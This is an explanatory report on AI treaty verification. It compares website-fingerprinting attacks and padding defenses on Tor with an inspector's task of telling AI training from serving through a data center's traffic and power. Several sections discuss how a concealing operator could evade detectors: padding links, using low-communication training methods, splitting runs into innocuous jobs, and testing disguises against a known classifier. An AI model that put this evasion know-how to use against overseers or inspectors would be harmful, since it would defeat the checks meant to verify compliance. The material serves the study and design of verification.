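# How well the website-fingerprinting threat model fits AI treaty inspection

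## The eavesdropper on a web user and the inspector at a data center

Website fingerprinting uses the sizes, directions and timing of encrypted packets to guess which web page someone is loading. Encryption hides a packet's contents, but an eavesdropper can still see when each packet passes and which way it travels, and different pages produce different sequences. Computer scientists have studied the problem for more than two decades, mostly as a threat to people who browse anonymously, and have developed new ways to disguise traffic in response to each new way of guessing.

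An inspector under a future treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) may face a similar problem. Suppose the treaty restricts the training of large new AI models but lets companies keep running existing models for their customers. From outside, a data center used for training can look the same as one used to serve customers, and both can be full of the same chips. The inspector has to work out which activity is happening, and network traffic is one of the few things an outsider can measure.

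Each problem has a threat model, a description of who the adversary is, what they see and control, and what counts as their success. The better the two threat models match, the more the privacy research can guide an inspector. Almost nobody has published a direct comparison, so any parallel between the two settings is an inference unless this report attributes it to a named author.

### How an observer fingerprints a page on Tor

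Most of the research concerns Tor, a volunteer-run network for browsing anonymously. Tor sends a user's traffic through three successive relays, called the guard, the middle and the exit, under layers of encryption. *Reality Check for Tor Website Fingerprinting in the Open World* (Shadbeh, Khajavi and Wang, 2026) explains that the guard sees the user's internet address and the exit sees the destination, but no single relay sees both. In website fingerprinting, the observer runs the guard relay or the user's internet service, so they already know who the user is and try to infer the destination from the pattern of the traffic.

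The observer first chooses pages of interest and loads each one many times through Tor on their own computers. Juarez, Afroz and colleagues (2014), in *A Critical Evaluation of Website Fingerprinting Attacks*, made 20 to 40 visits to each page. Shadbeh and colleagues made at least 200 from each of their machines. Each visit produces a recording, or trace. Cui, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Website Fingerprinting Attacks and Defenses in Tor*, write a trace as a list of pairs, (t₁, d₁), (t₂, d₂) and so on, with one pair per packet, where t is the time the packet passes and d is +1 if it leaves the user's computer and −1 if it arrives. The list omits packet size because Tor packs all data into 512-byte cells. Because the observer made the visits, they know which page produced each trace.

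The observer next trains a classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples how to label new ones. Early researchers picked the features by hand, such as the number of incoming packets or the length of the bursts in one direction. Neural networks now learn such features from the raw sequence. The observer then records traffic on the victim's link and, without decrypting anything, runs the classifier on the trace to find the page that fits best. Juarez and colleagues recount that the first attempt on Tor had a success rate of 3% on a set of 775 pages. Later classifiers passed 90% on sets of 100.

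Website-fingerprinting studies conventionally assume an observer who only watches traffic. Juarez and colleagues modeled an adversary who is "passive and local", and *PrismWF* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) still rules out modifying, injecting or dropping packets. An internet provider sees all of a user's traffic mixed together, whereas a guard relay can separate pages that load at the same time, because Tor gives each site its own circuit and the guard can read the circuit numbers. An observer who targets one person can imitate that person's software and connection when making the training recordings, but one who monitors thousands of people has to use the same classifier on everybody.

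The user can defend against the eavesdropper with padding, which adds dummy bytes or packets, and sometimes delays, so that the traffic reveals less. A stronger defense is cover traffic, which consists of whole dummy or unnecessary exchanges that hide or imitate another activity. Both defenses add overhead. Researchers measure bandwidth overhead as the extra volume divided by the original volume, so a defense that doubles the traffic has an overhead of 100%. They measure added delay in the same way.

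### Closed worlds, open worlds and the base rate

The simplest test of a classifier is the closed world, in which the user visits only pages on the observer's list and the classifier identifies which one. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a fair score in this setting. Real users also visit other pages, so researchers run open-world tests too, in which most visits are to pages outside the list. *Beyond a Single Perspective* (2025) represents those pages with one more class, "other", alongside the N monitored sites. The observer must now detect that a monitored visit has taken place before identifying the page.

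Open-world results need four terms. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of real cases that a detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, and the base rate is how common the thing looked for is among everything examined. Bayes' theorem ties them together:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

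Juarez and colleagues show how much the base rate matters, using a classifier that watched for four popular home pages with a recall of about 80% and a false-positive rate of 2.6%. If each of 30,000 pages is visited once, the classifier catches about three of the four monitored visits and wrongly flags some 780 of the other 29,996. Precision is 0.4%, so more than 99 of every 100 flags are wrong. With the same classifier, precision rose to 53% when they replaced the uniform visits with the habits of real users, who went to the four pages about 3.5% of the time. Shadbeh and colleagues, who tested classifiers against real Tor traffic, give the low base rate as one reason why a modest false-positive rate can make the method impractical.

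### What the inspector wants to know

Training creates a model. Over weeks or months, chips adjust its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior. Serving, or inference, runs the finished model to answer requests. The operator runs the data center and the inspector checks it, though many papers call them the "prover" and the "verifier". Declared work is the computation the operator says its chips are doing.

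In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) say the inspector must confirm that declared uses of computing power are accurately declared and within the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses at either known or hidden data centers. Traffic analysis can help only with the known ones, since an inspector cannot monitor the network link of a data center that has not been found. Baker and colleagues limit their scope to activities that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months, and they want methods that hold up against states determined to conceal a violation.

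In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) ask the narrower question of whether known chips are carrying out a training run above an agreed size. They also assume that the cheater is a well-resourced state, so they expect a data center's work to be hard to classify from outside measurements such as power consumption. They are more hopeful about physical access, which they think can often make up for technology that does not yet exist.

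Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, frame the question as a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the facility serves models, as declared, and the alternative is that a training run has replaced the serving. They measure electricity rather than network traffic, but their three types of operator apply to either. A compliant operator only serves models, a "benign" operator trains without trying to hide it, and a concealing operator trains, knows how the detector works and reshapes the workload to evade it. The label "benign" can mislead, because this operator also violates a treaty that forbids the training. On Tor, the benign operator's equivalent is a user who visits a monitored page without padding.

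### Why training and serving differ on the network

During training, many copies of the model run side by side, each on its own group of chips with a different portion of the data. Every copy computes gradients, the numbers used to update the weights. The copies then combine their gradients so that all make the same change. No copy can begin the next step until all have finished combining, as *When Scaling Fails* (2026) explains, so the slowest sets the pace for the rest. *HyGra* (2026) describes the resulting network traffic as periodic, with an exchange of gradients or parameters directly after each round of computation. Kimpson and colleagues put the rate at about one cycle per second and add that it drifts as hardware overheats or slows down.

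Serving has no such common rhythm, because each copy of a served model answers requests without needing anything from the other copies, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) note in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. The traffic depends on when customers send requests. *ServeGen* (2025) reports that requests to language models in commercial use often arrive in irregular bursts, though the pattern varies with the product. Requests to one general-purpose model came in bursts for two days straight, while requests to a role-playing model arrived smoothly for a whole day, probably because people typed them rather than software submitting them in batches.

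A data center that only serves models still has heavy internal traffic, because large models do not fit on one chip. Each copy is spread over a group of chips, sometimes more than a hundred, that exchange data heavily in both training and serving. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes training as sending several medium-to-large flows at a time, and serving as sending small and medium messages for which short delays matter most. The clearest difference is in the traffic between copies, which is several orders of magnitude greater in training.

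The interconnect is the network between the AI chips or servers inside a data center. The external link connects the data center to the outside world and carries user requests and replies, diagnostics, and remote administration. Network engineers call traffic inside the data center "east-west" and traffic across its boundary "north-south", as Cankaya explains in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*. Networks are also commonly divided by function. *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes a "frontend" network that loads datasets, saves snapshots of the model and handles monitoring, and a "backend" network that carries the communication generated by training. The two divisions nearly match, but Cankaya counts storage traffic as internal even though the frontend network carries it, and warns that data centers have no single standard layout. An inspector therefore has to establish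 what each cable carries before drawing conclusions from its traffic.

This distinction weakens the analogy with Tor. A web page is on the far side of the link that the eavesdropper watches, so loading it must send traffic across that link. A training run can take place entirely inside the building. The data may arrive long before, the finished model may leave long after or never, and the synchronization between copies does not use the external link. An inspector who, like the eavesdropper, can watch only that link misses the most distinctive traffic. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose recording everything that crosses the boundary so that an auditor can later demand an explanation. They acknowledge that their design is meant to stop the results of a hidden workload from getting out and does not directly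 prevent the workload.

### The two threat models side by side

| | A web user on Tor | A data center under a treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Who observes | An internet provider, the operator of a guard relay or someone on the local network | An inspector, whom the treaty may admit to the site |
| Who hides | The user, usually with publicly available tools | Possibly the operator, with a state's resources |
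| Who controls the endpoints | The user controls the browser and a third party runs the website | The operator controls the chips, the software, the schedule and the internal network |
| What is secret | Which page the user loads | Whether undeclared training is going on; also the operator's legitimate secrets, such as weights, data and code |
| Act or only watch | Only watch | May install devices, limit bandwidth, demand records or enter the building, as far as the treaty allows |
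| How long observation lasts | One page load at a time, though a guard relay may see the same user for months | Days to months |
| What an error costs | A false alarm pins a visit on the wrong person; a miss leaves one visit private | A false alarm accuses a state that complied; a miss lets a forbidden model through |

The row on control shows the largest difference. A Tor user can add dummy packets but has little control over how a website responds. In the threat model of Kimpson and colleagues, the operator controls everything behind the meter, including which jobs run, what else shares the facility and how power reaches the chips. The operator also knows the detector and its alarm threshold. The inspector owns the meter and chooses its specification, while a Tor eavesdropper has no such control over the network they watch.

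Privacy researchers who study Tor don't worry about protecting the user's other secrets from the eavesdropper. Cankaya, by contrast, assumes that the data center's operator and the inspector distrust each other. The operator wants to keep confidential data from the inspector, and the inspector wants assurance that the operator cannot evade the measurements. Even an inspector with full legal authority to look may have to work from partial information, because a state is unlikely to sign a treaty that gives its rival the weights of its best models.

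Observing for months gives the inspector many chances to catch a long training run, but it also produces more false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues mostly set their detector to a false-positive rate of 1% for each five-minute window. A day has 288 such windows, so an inspector who treated every flag as a finding would accuse an honest operator about three times a day. For judgments over a whole run, they use a much stricter rate of 0.1% per run. The inspector also needs a base rate, meaning how often states cheat. This is harder to estimate than how often people visit a web page, which researchers can count, because there is no record of past treaties on AI training.

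The "attacker" in the privacy papers, who reads the traffic, corresponds to the inspector, and the "defender", who disguises it, corresponds to a possible cheater. A padding scheme that reduces a classifier to guesswork therefore helps Tor users but hurts inspection, while a classifier that still works on padded traffic does the opposite. The term "adaptive adversary", an opponent who knows the detector or defense and adjusts to it, also refers to a different party. In the survey by Cui and colleagues, it means an eavesdropper who retrains the classifier on padded traffic. At the data center, the more worrying adversary is an operator with something to hide, who can study the detector first and design the workload around it.

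These comparisons lead to three views of what the research means for an inspector. The first is that the findings favor the inspector, because if padding often fails to disguise something as small as a page load, it should be even less likely to disguise months of synchronized training. The second is that the operator's control of the whole facility cancels that advantage, since the party with something to hide also produces nearly all the evidence. The third is that the inspector should use the treaty's powers to make the operator account for the traffic, instead of guessing from patterns.

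## The view that the research favors the inspector

Since the 1990s, computer scientists have designed defenses that disguise web traffic, and other computer scientists have defeated most of them. *Lightening the Load* (Khajavi and Wang, 2025) lists the strongest published attack on each of eight well-known defenses. Against five of the eight, the attacker's classifier identifies the right page at least two-thirds of the time.

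An optimist about treaty inspection concludes from the failure of these defenses that a cheater who relies on padding will probably be caught. The strength of that inference depends on why the defenses failed.

### Fixed packet sizes and fixed rates

The simplest padding enlarges packets so that their lengths reveal less. In *Peek-a-Boo, I Still See You* (2012), Dyer, Coull and colleagues tested nine schemes of this general kind on recordings of encrypted web traffic. In most of their comparisons, the classifier had to pick the right page out of 128, where a random guess is right 0.7% of the time. One strong classifier was right 97% of the time on undisguised traffic. Padding every packet to the maximum length added 58% to the traffic and lowered the classifier's accuracy only to 90%. The most effective scheme, which made one page's packet lengths resemble another's, lowered it to 82%.

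None of the nine schemes changed the total amount of data much. Dyer and colleagues therefore built a classifier that used only the total bytes sent in each direction. Against the most effective scheme, it picked the right page 41% of the time when there were 128 candidates and 98% of the time when there were two.

An inspector also has only two answers to choose between, training or serving, which makes the 98% result look encouraging, but those two classes vary much more than the pages in the experiment did. Each page loaded in much the same way every time, while serving is a whole category of activity whose traffic rises and falls with customer demand.

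Dyer and colleagues next asked whether padding could work if overhead hardly mattered. They tested the Buffered Fixed-Length Obfuscator (BuFLO), which sends packets of one size at a fixed interval for at least a minimum time, using dummy packets when no real data is waiting. An eavesdropper learns nothing from individual packets. But a page that needs longer than the minimum keeps the connection running until it finishes, so the eavesdropper sees how long that took and, because the rate is constant, how much data passed.

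BuFLO's results depended heavily on its settings. With 1,000-byte packets every 40 milliseconds and no minimum time, it added 94% to the traffic, and the best classifier still identified the right page out of 128 in 27% of cases. With 1,500-byte packets every 20 milliseconds for at least ten seconds, accuracy fell to 5%, but the overhead reached 419%. The first setting also helped a classifier that used only total loading time. Its accuracy rose from 10% to 27% because slowing the transfer widened the differences in loading time between pages.

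### Rounding the totals up

*A Systematic Approach to Developing and Evaluating Website Fingerprinting Defenses* (Cai, Nithyanand and colleagues, 2014) proposes Tamaraw, a defense meant to close this leak. Tamaraw also sends fixed-size packets at fixed intervals, but it sends incoming traffic at a faster rate than outgoing. It then adds dummy packets until the count in each direction reaches a multiple of a set number. Two pages that round up to the same pair of totals look identical, so no classifier can tell them apart.

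Rounding helps only if different pages end up with the same total. If three pages need 420, 980 and 1,010 packets and L is 500, they are rounded up to 500, 1,000 and 1,500. This increases the combined traffic from 2,410 packets to 3,000, an overhead of 24%, but an eavesdropper who knows the three pages can still identify each one. The gap between the two most similar pages even grows from 30 packets to 500. Setting L to 1,500 makes all three look the same, at an overhead of 87%.

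A defender who knows all the pages in advance can do better. Padding all three to 1,010 packets hides them completely and adds only 26% to the traffic. Simon, Petrui and colleagues (2022) prove in *Minimizing Information Leakage under Padding Constraints* that the least revealing scheme pads each file to the size of another file in the collection. They also study limits on how much any file may grow. If no page in the example may more than double in size, the 420-packet page cannot reach 980 packets, so it stays exposed however the other two are padded.

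Cai and colleagues measured Tamaraw against an ideal attacker, who can tell two pages apart unless their traffic is identical. If a defense sorts n equally likely pages into k groups, with identical traffic within each group, the attacker guesses correctly 1/s of the time in a group of s pages. Each group therefore contributes s × 1/s = 1 to the expected number of correct answers, and average accuracy over all the pages is k/n.

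Across 800 popular sites, each defense added about 130% to the traffic. Tamaraw produced 18 groups, which limits any attacker to 2.25% accuracy, while BuFLO produced 553, which raises the limit to 69%. The two defenses treat individual packets in nearly the same way, so most of the gap comes from how they handle totals.

### Filling gaps and pairing pages

Tor's users already put up with slow connections, and constant-rate padding slows those connections further. Juarez, Imani and colleagues (2015), in *Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense*, calculated that BuFLO and related defenses can make a page take up to three times as long to load. They designed WTF-PAD to add no delay by forwarding real packets immediately and putting dummy packets in the gaps.

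After each real packet, WTF-PAD draws a waiting time from a table based on ordinary web traffic. If more real data arrives before the time runs out, it draws again. If nothing arrives, it sends a dummy packet and begins a fake burst, using a second table of much shorter delays. The fake burst fills an unusually long pause, which might have identified the page, with what looks like normal activity. In a test on 100 home pages, WTF-PAD cut the accuracy of the best attack at the time from 91% to 20%, using less than 60% extra bandwidth.

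Wang and Goldberg (2017), in *Walkie-Talkie*, made pages look alike in pairs. Their modified browser waits for everything it has requested to arrive before it asks for more, so the two ends take turns sending and the traffic becomes a series of alternating bursts. Suppose a sensitive page produces bursts of 3 packets out, 40 in, 5 out and 60 in, while an innocuous page produces 4, 30, 2 and 90. Padding each burst to the larger of the two gives 4, 40, 5 and 90 for both pages.

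The defense added 31% to bandwidth and 34% to loading time. Wang and Goldberg argued that even future attacks could not defeat it, because a classifier cannot tell identical traffic apart. However, the user's software needs a database of burst patterns, which somebody has to keep up to date.

### Deep Fingerprinting and later attacks

By 2018, WTF-PAD and Walkie-Talkie were the leading candidate defenses for Tor. In *Deep Fingerprinting*, Sirinam and Juarez (2018) tested both against a convolutional neural network, a type of program developed for recognizing objects in images. They used 1,000 recordings of each of 95 sites, compared with 40 per page in the original test of WTF-PAD, and trained the network on traffic that already included the padding. The network identified 98.3% of undefended visits and 90.7% of visits under WTF-PAD.

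The new network could find an identifying pattern anywhere in a recording, much as an image classifier can find a dog anywhere in a picture. WTF-PAD disturbs some patterns at random and leaves others almost intact. The attack also worked in an open-world test with 20,000 unmonitored sites. At one setting, 96% of the network's flags on WTF-PAD traffic were correct, and it detected 68% of visits to monitored sites.

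Walkie-Talkie worked better, holding the network's accuracy to 49.7%, just under the 50% limit that pairing should impose. The real page was among the network's top two candidates 98.4% of the time, so the network could usually identify the pair but not which of its two pages was the real one. The pairing also had to work in both directions, because accuracy rose to 87.2% when page A was made to look like page B but B was not made to look like A.

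Later attacks were much more successful against Walkie-Talkie. Khajavi and Wang credit Robust Fingerprinting with 93.9% accuracy against it, which is possible only if the paired pages do not match exactly. They point out that the 50% limit assumes the defender knows the entire traffic sequence beforehand, and that a randomized version without this requirement loses the guarantee. Timing may also help identify pages. Holland, Oh and colleagues (2023) note in *DeTorrent* that Tik-Tok, an attack that added timing information to the Deep Fingerprinting network, did especially well against Walkie-Talkie.

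The table gives the overheads and the highest accuracy that Sirinam and Juarez measured, followed by the accuracy of the strongest attack that Khajavi and Wang list. The two accuracy columns come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| Defense | Extra bandwidth | Added delay | Best attack in the 2018 test | Strongest attack listed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
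| BuFLO | 246% | 137% | 13.5% | Not listed |
| Tamaraw | 328% | 242% | 16.8% | 25.3% |
| WTF-PAD | 64% | 0% | 90.7% | 96.6% |
| Walkie-Talkie | 31% | 34% | 49.7% | 93.9% |

Researchers have kept developing defenses too. DeTorrent trains two neural networks against each other, one to schedule dummy packets and the other to recognize the page despite them. Even when Holland and colleagues let the attacker retrain on the padded traffic, as a real eavesdropper could, DeTorrent reduced the Tik-Tok attack's accuracy from 93.4% to 31.9%, with 98.9% extra bandwidth and no deliberate delay. This is better evidence than the original test of WTF-PAD, though it covers only the attacks that existed at the time.

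Khajavi and Wang have tried to reduce Tamaraw's overhead. Their version starts each page at a cautious constant rate. Once it has seen enough traffic to assign the page to a group of similar pages, it switches to a rate that suits that group. In its high-privacy mode, no attacker can exceed 30% accuracy. In its lowest-overhead mode, total overhead is 99 percentage points lower than with the original Tamaraw.

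The newest attacks are designed to need less computation and to be easier to reuse. Deep Fingerprinting took about an hour to train on a graphics processor and about ten hours without one. *Local Order Matters* (2026) presents a small network for defended Tor traffic that can be trained on an ordinary processor. *SCSM* (2026) offers a general traffic model that an attacker can transfer to new conditions, which would reduce the need to retrain when websites or connections change. Pan and colleagues designed their classifier to examine traffic at several scales at once.

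### Two lessons from the failures

Defenses that disguise the details of traffic tend to leave its totals visible. Padding every packet to the same length left the number of packets visible, and BuFLO's steady rate left the duration visible. Robust Fingerprinting counts the packets that pass in each direction during 44-millisecond slots, so the small timing shifts that many defenses introduce have little effect on it. Cui and colleagues add in their survey that no defense can change the direction in which a packet travels. Defenses can also fail on details. Deep Fingerprinting beat WTF-PAD by finding local patterns that the padding had missed. But hiding a total always requires enough dummy data to make up the difference, whereas rearranging small details can add little overhead.

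The record also shows that a defense looks better than it is when its designers test it only against existing attacks. Wang and Goldberg give the early example of traffic morphing, published in 2009. Its designers tested it against a 2006 attack that relied on packet lengths, the feature the defense altered, and it later failed against a classifier that used packet order. WTF-PAD had the same problem. The k-nearest-neighbors classifier it had originally defeated still scored only 16% in the 2018 experiment, so anyone who relied on that test would have thought the defense was sound. Three other attacks in the same experiment, all simpler than Deep Fingerprinting, scored between 60% and 69%.

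The gap is wide for BuFLO. At an overhead of about 130%, the best classifier available to Dyer and colleagues found the right page 14% of the time. The ideal attacker of Cai and colleagues reached 69% at a similar overhead, even with 800 sites to choose from instead of 128. Part of the difference is artificial, because the ideal attacker does not face the ordinary variation between page loads. Still, the 14% measures only what one set of attackers could do in 2012.

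This second lesson is discouraging for a cheating operator, who can test a disguise against every published detector and still not know whether it will beat the next one. If the treaty lets the inspector keep traffic recordings, the inspector can search them years later with a better classifier. A late discovery would not undo the training, but the prospect of one might deter a state that expects to remain under inspection.

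This advantage depends on having suitable examples. Sirinam and Juarez could train their network on padded traffic because anyone can run the padding software. An inspector would need either recordings of disguised AI training runs or a method that works without them.

### Why training may be harder to hide than a page

The most important coarse quantity at a data center is the traffic between copies of a model, which is far heavier in training than in serving. Padding can only add to that traffic, so it cannot make a training run look like serving, just as it cannot make the large page in the rounding example look like the small one. To hide the run, the operator has to make heavy traffic between copies look normal for a facility that only serves customers, or train in a way that needs less communication.

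People who build detectors for AI workloads make a similar argument about physical traces. Synchronized training also produces a cycle in a facility's power draw, which Kimpson and colleagues use for detection. To flatten the cycle, an operator can keep the chips busy with useless work while they exchange results, or loosen the synchronization. Useless work consumes electricity and hardware time, and looser synchronization can slow the training or make it less effective. Hiding the network pattern may leave the power pattern intact, so the operator has to suppress both.

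A long inspection may also help the inspector. Suppose a test judges any single hour correctly only 55% of the time. If its errors were independent, a majority vote over 1,000 hours (about six weeks) would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Juarez and colleagues mention a similar risk for Tor users, because an eavesdropper who sees repeated visits to a site can become more confident with each one.

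Results from different hours are probably not independent, however. A disguise that fools the test in one hour will probably fool it in the next, because the same software generates the disguise in both. Repeating the test adds nothing when two activities generate identical traffic. Cai and colleagues make this point about Tamaraw, whose groups stay indistinguishable however many times the attacker watches. Months of observation can therefore expose a disguise only if it leaks at least a little information.

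### The defenses that held

The main objection to the optimistic view is that the failed defenses had to work within very tight limits on added traffic and delay. Volunteers supply Tor's bandwidth, and its developers avoid adding delay because the network is already slow. Sirinam and Juarez dismissed BuFLO and Tamaraw as impractical for Tor even though no attack in their experiment exceeded 17% accuracy against either. Researchers then concentrated on defenses with lower overhead, which account for most of the failures, so the record is mainly evidence about light padding.

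Strong padding has a much better record. According to Khajavi and Wang, nobody has broken Tamaraw in the decade since its publication, and the best attack on their list reaches 25.3%. Cai and colleagues also tested a stronger setting that added 687% to the traffic and limited even the ideal attacker to 0.4% accuracy on 800 sites. These limits follow from the way the defense groups pages, so a better classifier cannot exceed them as long as the software works as designed.

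Strong protection may also come to need less bandwidth. Cai, Nithyanand and Johnson (2014), in *New Approaches to Website Fingerprinting Defenses*, calculated the least bandwidth that any defense could use for a given level of security. They assumed an attacker who sees only the total size of each page, since a defense that fails against this attacker will also fail against one who sees more. The defense that uses the least bandwidth against such an attacker sorts the pages by size, divides them into groups and pads each page to the largest in its group. Using the same approach, the Tamaraw study found that its defense needed 31 times the minimum overhead at one setting and about 7 times at another. The minimum is based only on size, so a complete defense may never reach it, but the gap leaves considerable room for improvement.

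A data-center operator does not share Tor's limits. The operator can buy spare network capacity, and a training run has no user waiting for a page to load, though delay still slows the run. Whether a state can afford padding depends on which link it has to pad and how heavily that link is already loaded. If it can, the long list of broken web defenses is little reassurance to the inspector, because a link that always carries the same volume of encrypted data, whatever the chips are doing, has no variation for a traffic classifier to detect.

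## The view that an operator who controls the facility escapes the comparison

An operator who controls the whole facility does not have to rely on padding, and can change the training itself so that there is less traffic to hide. On this view, the record of broken web defenses is therefore a poor guide for an inspector. The people who designed those defenses could not alter the website, so they had to disguise whatever traffic it produced.

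### What the operator controls

A data center's operator can change the activity that inspectors are trying to detect, as a Tor user could if they owned the website and were free to rebuild its pages until they all loaded alike. The operator chooses the training method, and some methods need far less communication than others. In methods developed to train one model on computers far apart, each group of chips works alone for a hundred steps or more before the groups combine their results. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such methods, together with compression, could reduce the traffic between groups by a factor of about 10,000. The estimate is rough because it multiplies results from separate experiments, some on small models. If it is even approximately right, the operator can shrink the most distinctive sign of training before adding any padding.

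The operator also decides when jobs run and on which chips, and keeps the records of both. Even the customers may not be genuine, since the requests arriving over the external link could come from computers the operator's government controls. An inspector may have little besides the operator's records to check the traffic against, whereas a Tor eavesdropper does not depend on the user's records.

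*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of evader. A cloud tenant rents chips and controls the programs that run on them, but not the underlying operating system or hardware. A hardware operator owns or runs the facility, controls all the software and can reschedule the work. A Tor user is more like the tenant, because they control one program on a network that other people run.

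This difference affects what the inspector can believe. Rahman and Tajdari's detector uses readings from sensors built into Nvidia chips, such as power, temperature and memory use. They say that for it to work against a hardware operator, the chips need protection that stops the operator from disabling, altering or faking the readings. Software alone cannot provide that protection.

They also argue that both kinds of evader face the same physical constraint. Training includes a backward pass, which works out how to change the model's weights and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass that produces an answer. Neither evader can avoid using the energy this takes. However, the constraint is on the total energy for the training run, so a patient operator could still use it more slowly.

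### Classifying work from outside measurements

Scher and Thiergart consider a cheater that might spend billions of dollars on AI and billions more on evading inspection, so they want inspection to make violations many times more expensive, for example by making a forbidden training run take over 100 times as long. Most outside measurements fall far short of this. An operator might make training resemble serving by accepting a slowdown of about 20%. In an example less favorable to the operator, training uses 40% of the chips' capacity and serving uses 20%. Reducing training to 20% would double either the time or the number of chips it needs, which a determined state might still accept.

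Their appendix considers a range of measurements, and they describe the differences between training and serving as speculative.

| Measurement | Why it might reveal training | Scher and Thiergart's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden changes across many chips | Thousands of chips start work or save their progress together | Probably easy to disguise at a small cost in speed |
| How hard each chip works | Training often uses more of a chip's capacity | Probably possible to disguise at a moderate cost, such as 20% |
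| Power draw | It may indicate how hard the chips are working | Similar weaknesses, and the link to chip use may be loose |
| Number of chips on one job | A large training run uses thousands of chips for many days | Unlikely to work against a state |
| Numerical precision | Some people assume that training needs more precise numbers | Unreliable, because developers have trained large models at low precision |
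| Traffic within a server | The pattern may show how the chips divide up the work | Possibly little use, because training and serving both benefit from dividing a model among nearby chips |
| Direction of traffic between chips | Serving does not send gradients backward through the model | Probably needs special network equipment, and the ease of disguise is unclear |
| Changes to weights in memory | Training updates the weights repeatedly | Unclear how to measure it or how reliable it would be |
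| Traffic between groups of chips | Copies of the model exchange gradients during training | Potentially hard to disguise if the inspector also limits the bandwidth |

Scher and Thiergart consider even some very conspicuous signs easy to disguise. During the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, for example, power use across the data center changed instantly by tens of megawatts, but they expect that an operator could smooth out such changes with little loss of speed.

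The number of chips on one job is a useful clue for a commercial cloud company because, among its many unrelated customers, one who occupies thousands of chips for weeks stands out. Scher and Thiergart write that under a treaty there is "effectively one customer", because a state may be coordinating all the jobs. The state can split a large training run into smaller jobs that look innocuous, and run them one after another or side by side.

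A private developer could try the same trick by spreading a run across several cloud companies. Rahman and Tajdari point out that proposals for catching this depend on each company being able to classify the work on its own chips. A state that controls all the data centers involved does not have to deceive an independent host.

Cankaya doubts that totals would be enough even if they were accurate. The total amount of training computation, or the share of a facility's computing power that goes to training, is weak evidence of whether each job followed the rules. Two data centers might both spend 30% of their time on training while one adjusts permitted models and the other builds a forbidden one. Totals are informative in web fingerprinting because each page tends to have its own. This is one of the main lessons from that field, but it applies less well to data centers because no fixed total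 corresponds to compliance.

Scher and Thiergart still propose using outside measurements, combined with temporary access to the operator's code. The operator runs its most common permitted workloads while an inspector reads the code to confirm what is running and records measurements such as power draw and network activity. The inspector uses these recordings to build a classifier, then gives up access to the code. If later measurements differ from the recordings, the inspector can ask to see the code again. This is a signature check, and it needs no examples of violations because it flags whatever differs from recordings of declared work.

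A classifier built in another country might fail because the operator uses different chips or software. The method avoids this problem by using recordings from the facility under inspection. It also makes cheating harder, because the operator has to match a particular permitted workload instead of just avoiding the usual signs of training.

Scher and Thiergart are optimistic about this approach but leave several questions open. They do not know how much a workload's measurements vary over time, and inspectors may struggle to confirm that the code they read is the code that is running. Each new type of workload also requires another period of access. They take encouragement from earlier studies that classified workloads successfully, but nobody in those studies was trying to hide anything.

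### Whether the detector can stay secret

A web eavesdropper never has to show the classifier to the person being watched. Rahman and Tajdari treat losing this secrecy as a disaster, comparable to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its classifier. Their detector performed worst against an evader with this kind of knowledge, with a detection rate of 43%.

When the states involved distrust each other, the operator may be able to learn how the classifier works without stealing it. A state is unlikely to accept an accusation based on a device it has never examined, because its rival could have designed the device to raise false alarms or collect secrets. Baker and colleagues therefore envisage both sides vetting the devices that intercept traffic between chips. If the vetting also covers the classifier, the operator can build a copy and test disguises against it in private. Inspectors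 would then normally face an opponent who knows the detector, as the concealing operator of Kimpson and colleagues does.

There may be ways to vet a detector without seeing everything inside it. Scher and Thiergart describe a classifier that one country writes and another runs on the requests and replies of its own models. The second country can confirm that the classifier sends back only a short verdict, such as "permitted" or "not permitted", but cannot see the verdict or how the classifier reaches it. A multinational committee, working on computers with no outside connection, could then examine anything the classifier flags.

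That proposal concerns the content of requests, but an inspector might apply the same principle to traffic measurements. Doing so would protect the operator's secrets better than it would protect against a false accusation. The inspected state would know that little information is leaving, but it could not tell whether the classifier is fair until the committee looks at the evidence.

A state can also keep its own methods private and use them only to decide where to look. Baker and colleagues treat national intelligence as a separate layer of verification that a state may be able to carry out alone. However, other countries have more difficulty checking its conclusions. A secret classifier could therefore prompt a request for an inspection, but it would be weak proof of a violation.

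Another partial answer is to publish the method but keep the timing secret, so that the operator has to maintain the disguise continuously. If the inspector measures a random 2% of hours and the disguise fails for a total of 100 hours, the chance of measuring at least one of those hours is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Secret timing is therefore effective against an operator who makes mistakes or maintains the disguise only for expected visits, but it does not help against a disguise that works all the time.

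### Why imitations fail

Research on censorship gives a reason to doubt the claim that control of both ends is enough. Some governments block Tor, so developers have built tools that make Tor traffic resemble traffic those governments allow, such as video calls. The censor then has to distinguish real calls from imitations.

The censor's task is closer to the inspector's than guessing which page someone has loaded. The censor compares traffic with the permitted activity it appears to be, much as an inspector compares traffic with declared work. The people hiding the traffic run their own software at both ends of the connection. The censor can also delay or drop packets, or send messages and watch for a response.

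*The Parrot is Dead* (Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov, 2013) examined three of these tools and found that even a weak censor could recognize a single disguised connection. SkypeMorph, for instance, copied the sizes and timing of packets in a Skype video call, but not the second connection that a real call uses for control messages. A censor could notice that this connection was missing without any statistical analysis.

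They then considered an improved version with a fake control connection. When they dropped a few packets from a real Skype call, traffic on its control connection immediately increased, probably because the two ends were renegotiating the quality of the call. Dummy traffic on a fake connection would not react this way. The imitator would have to reproduce how the two connections interact as well as how each one looks.

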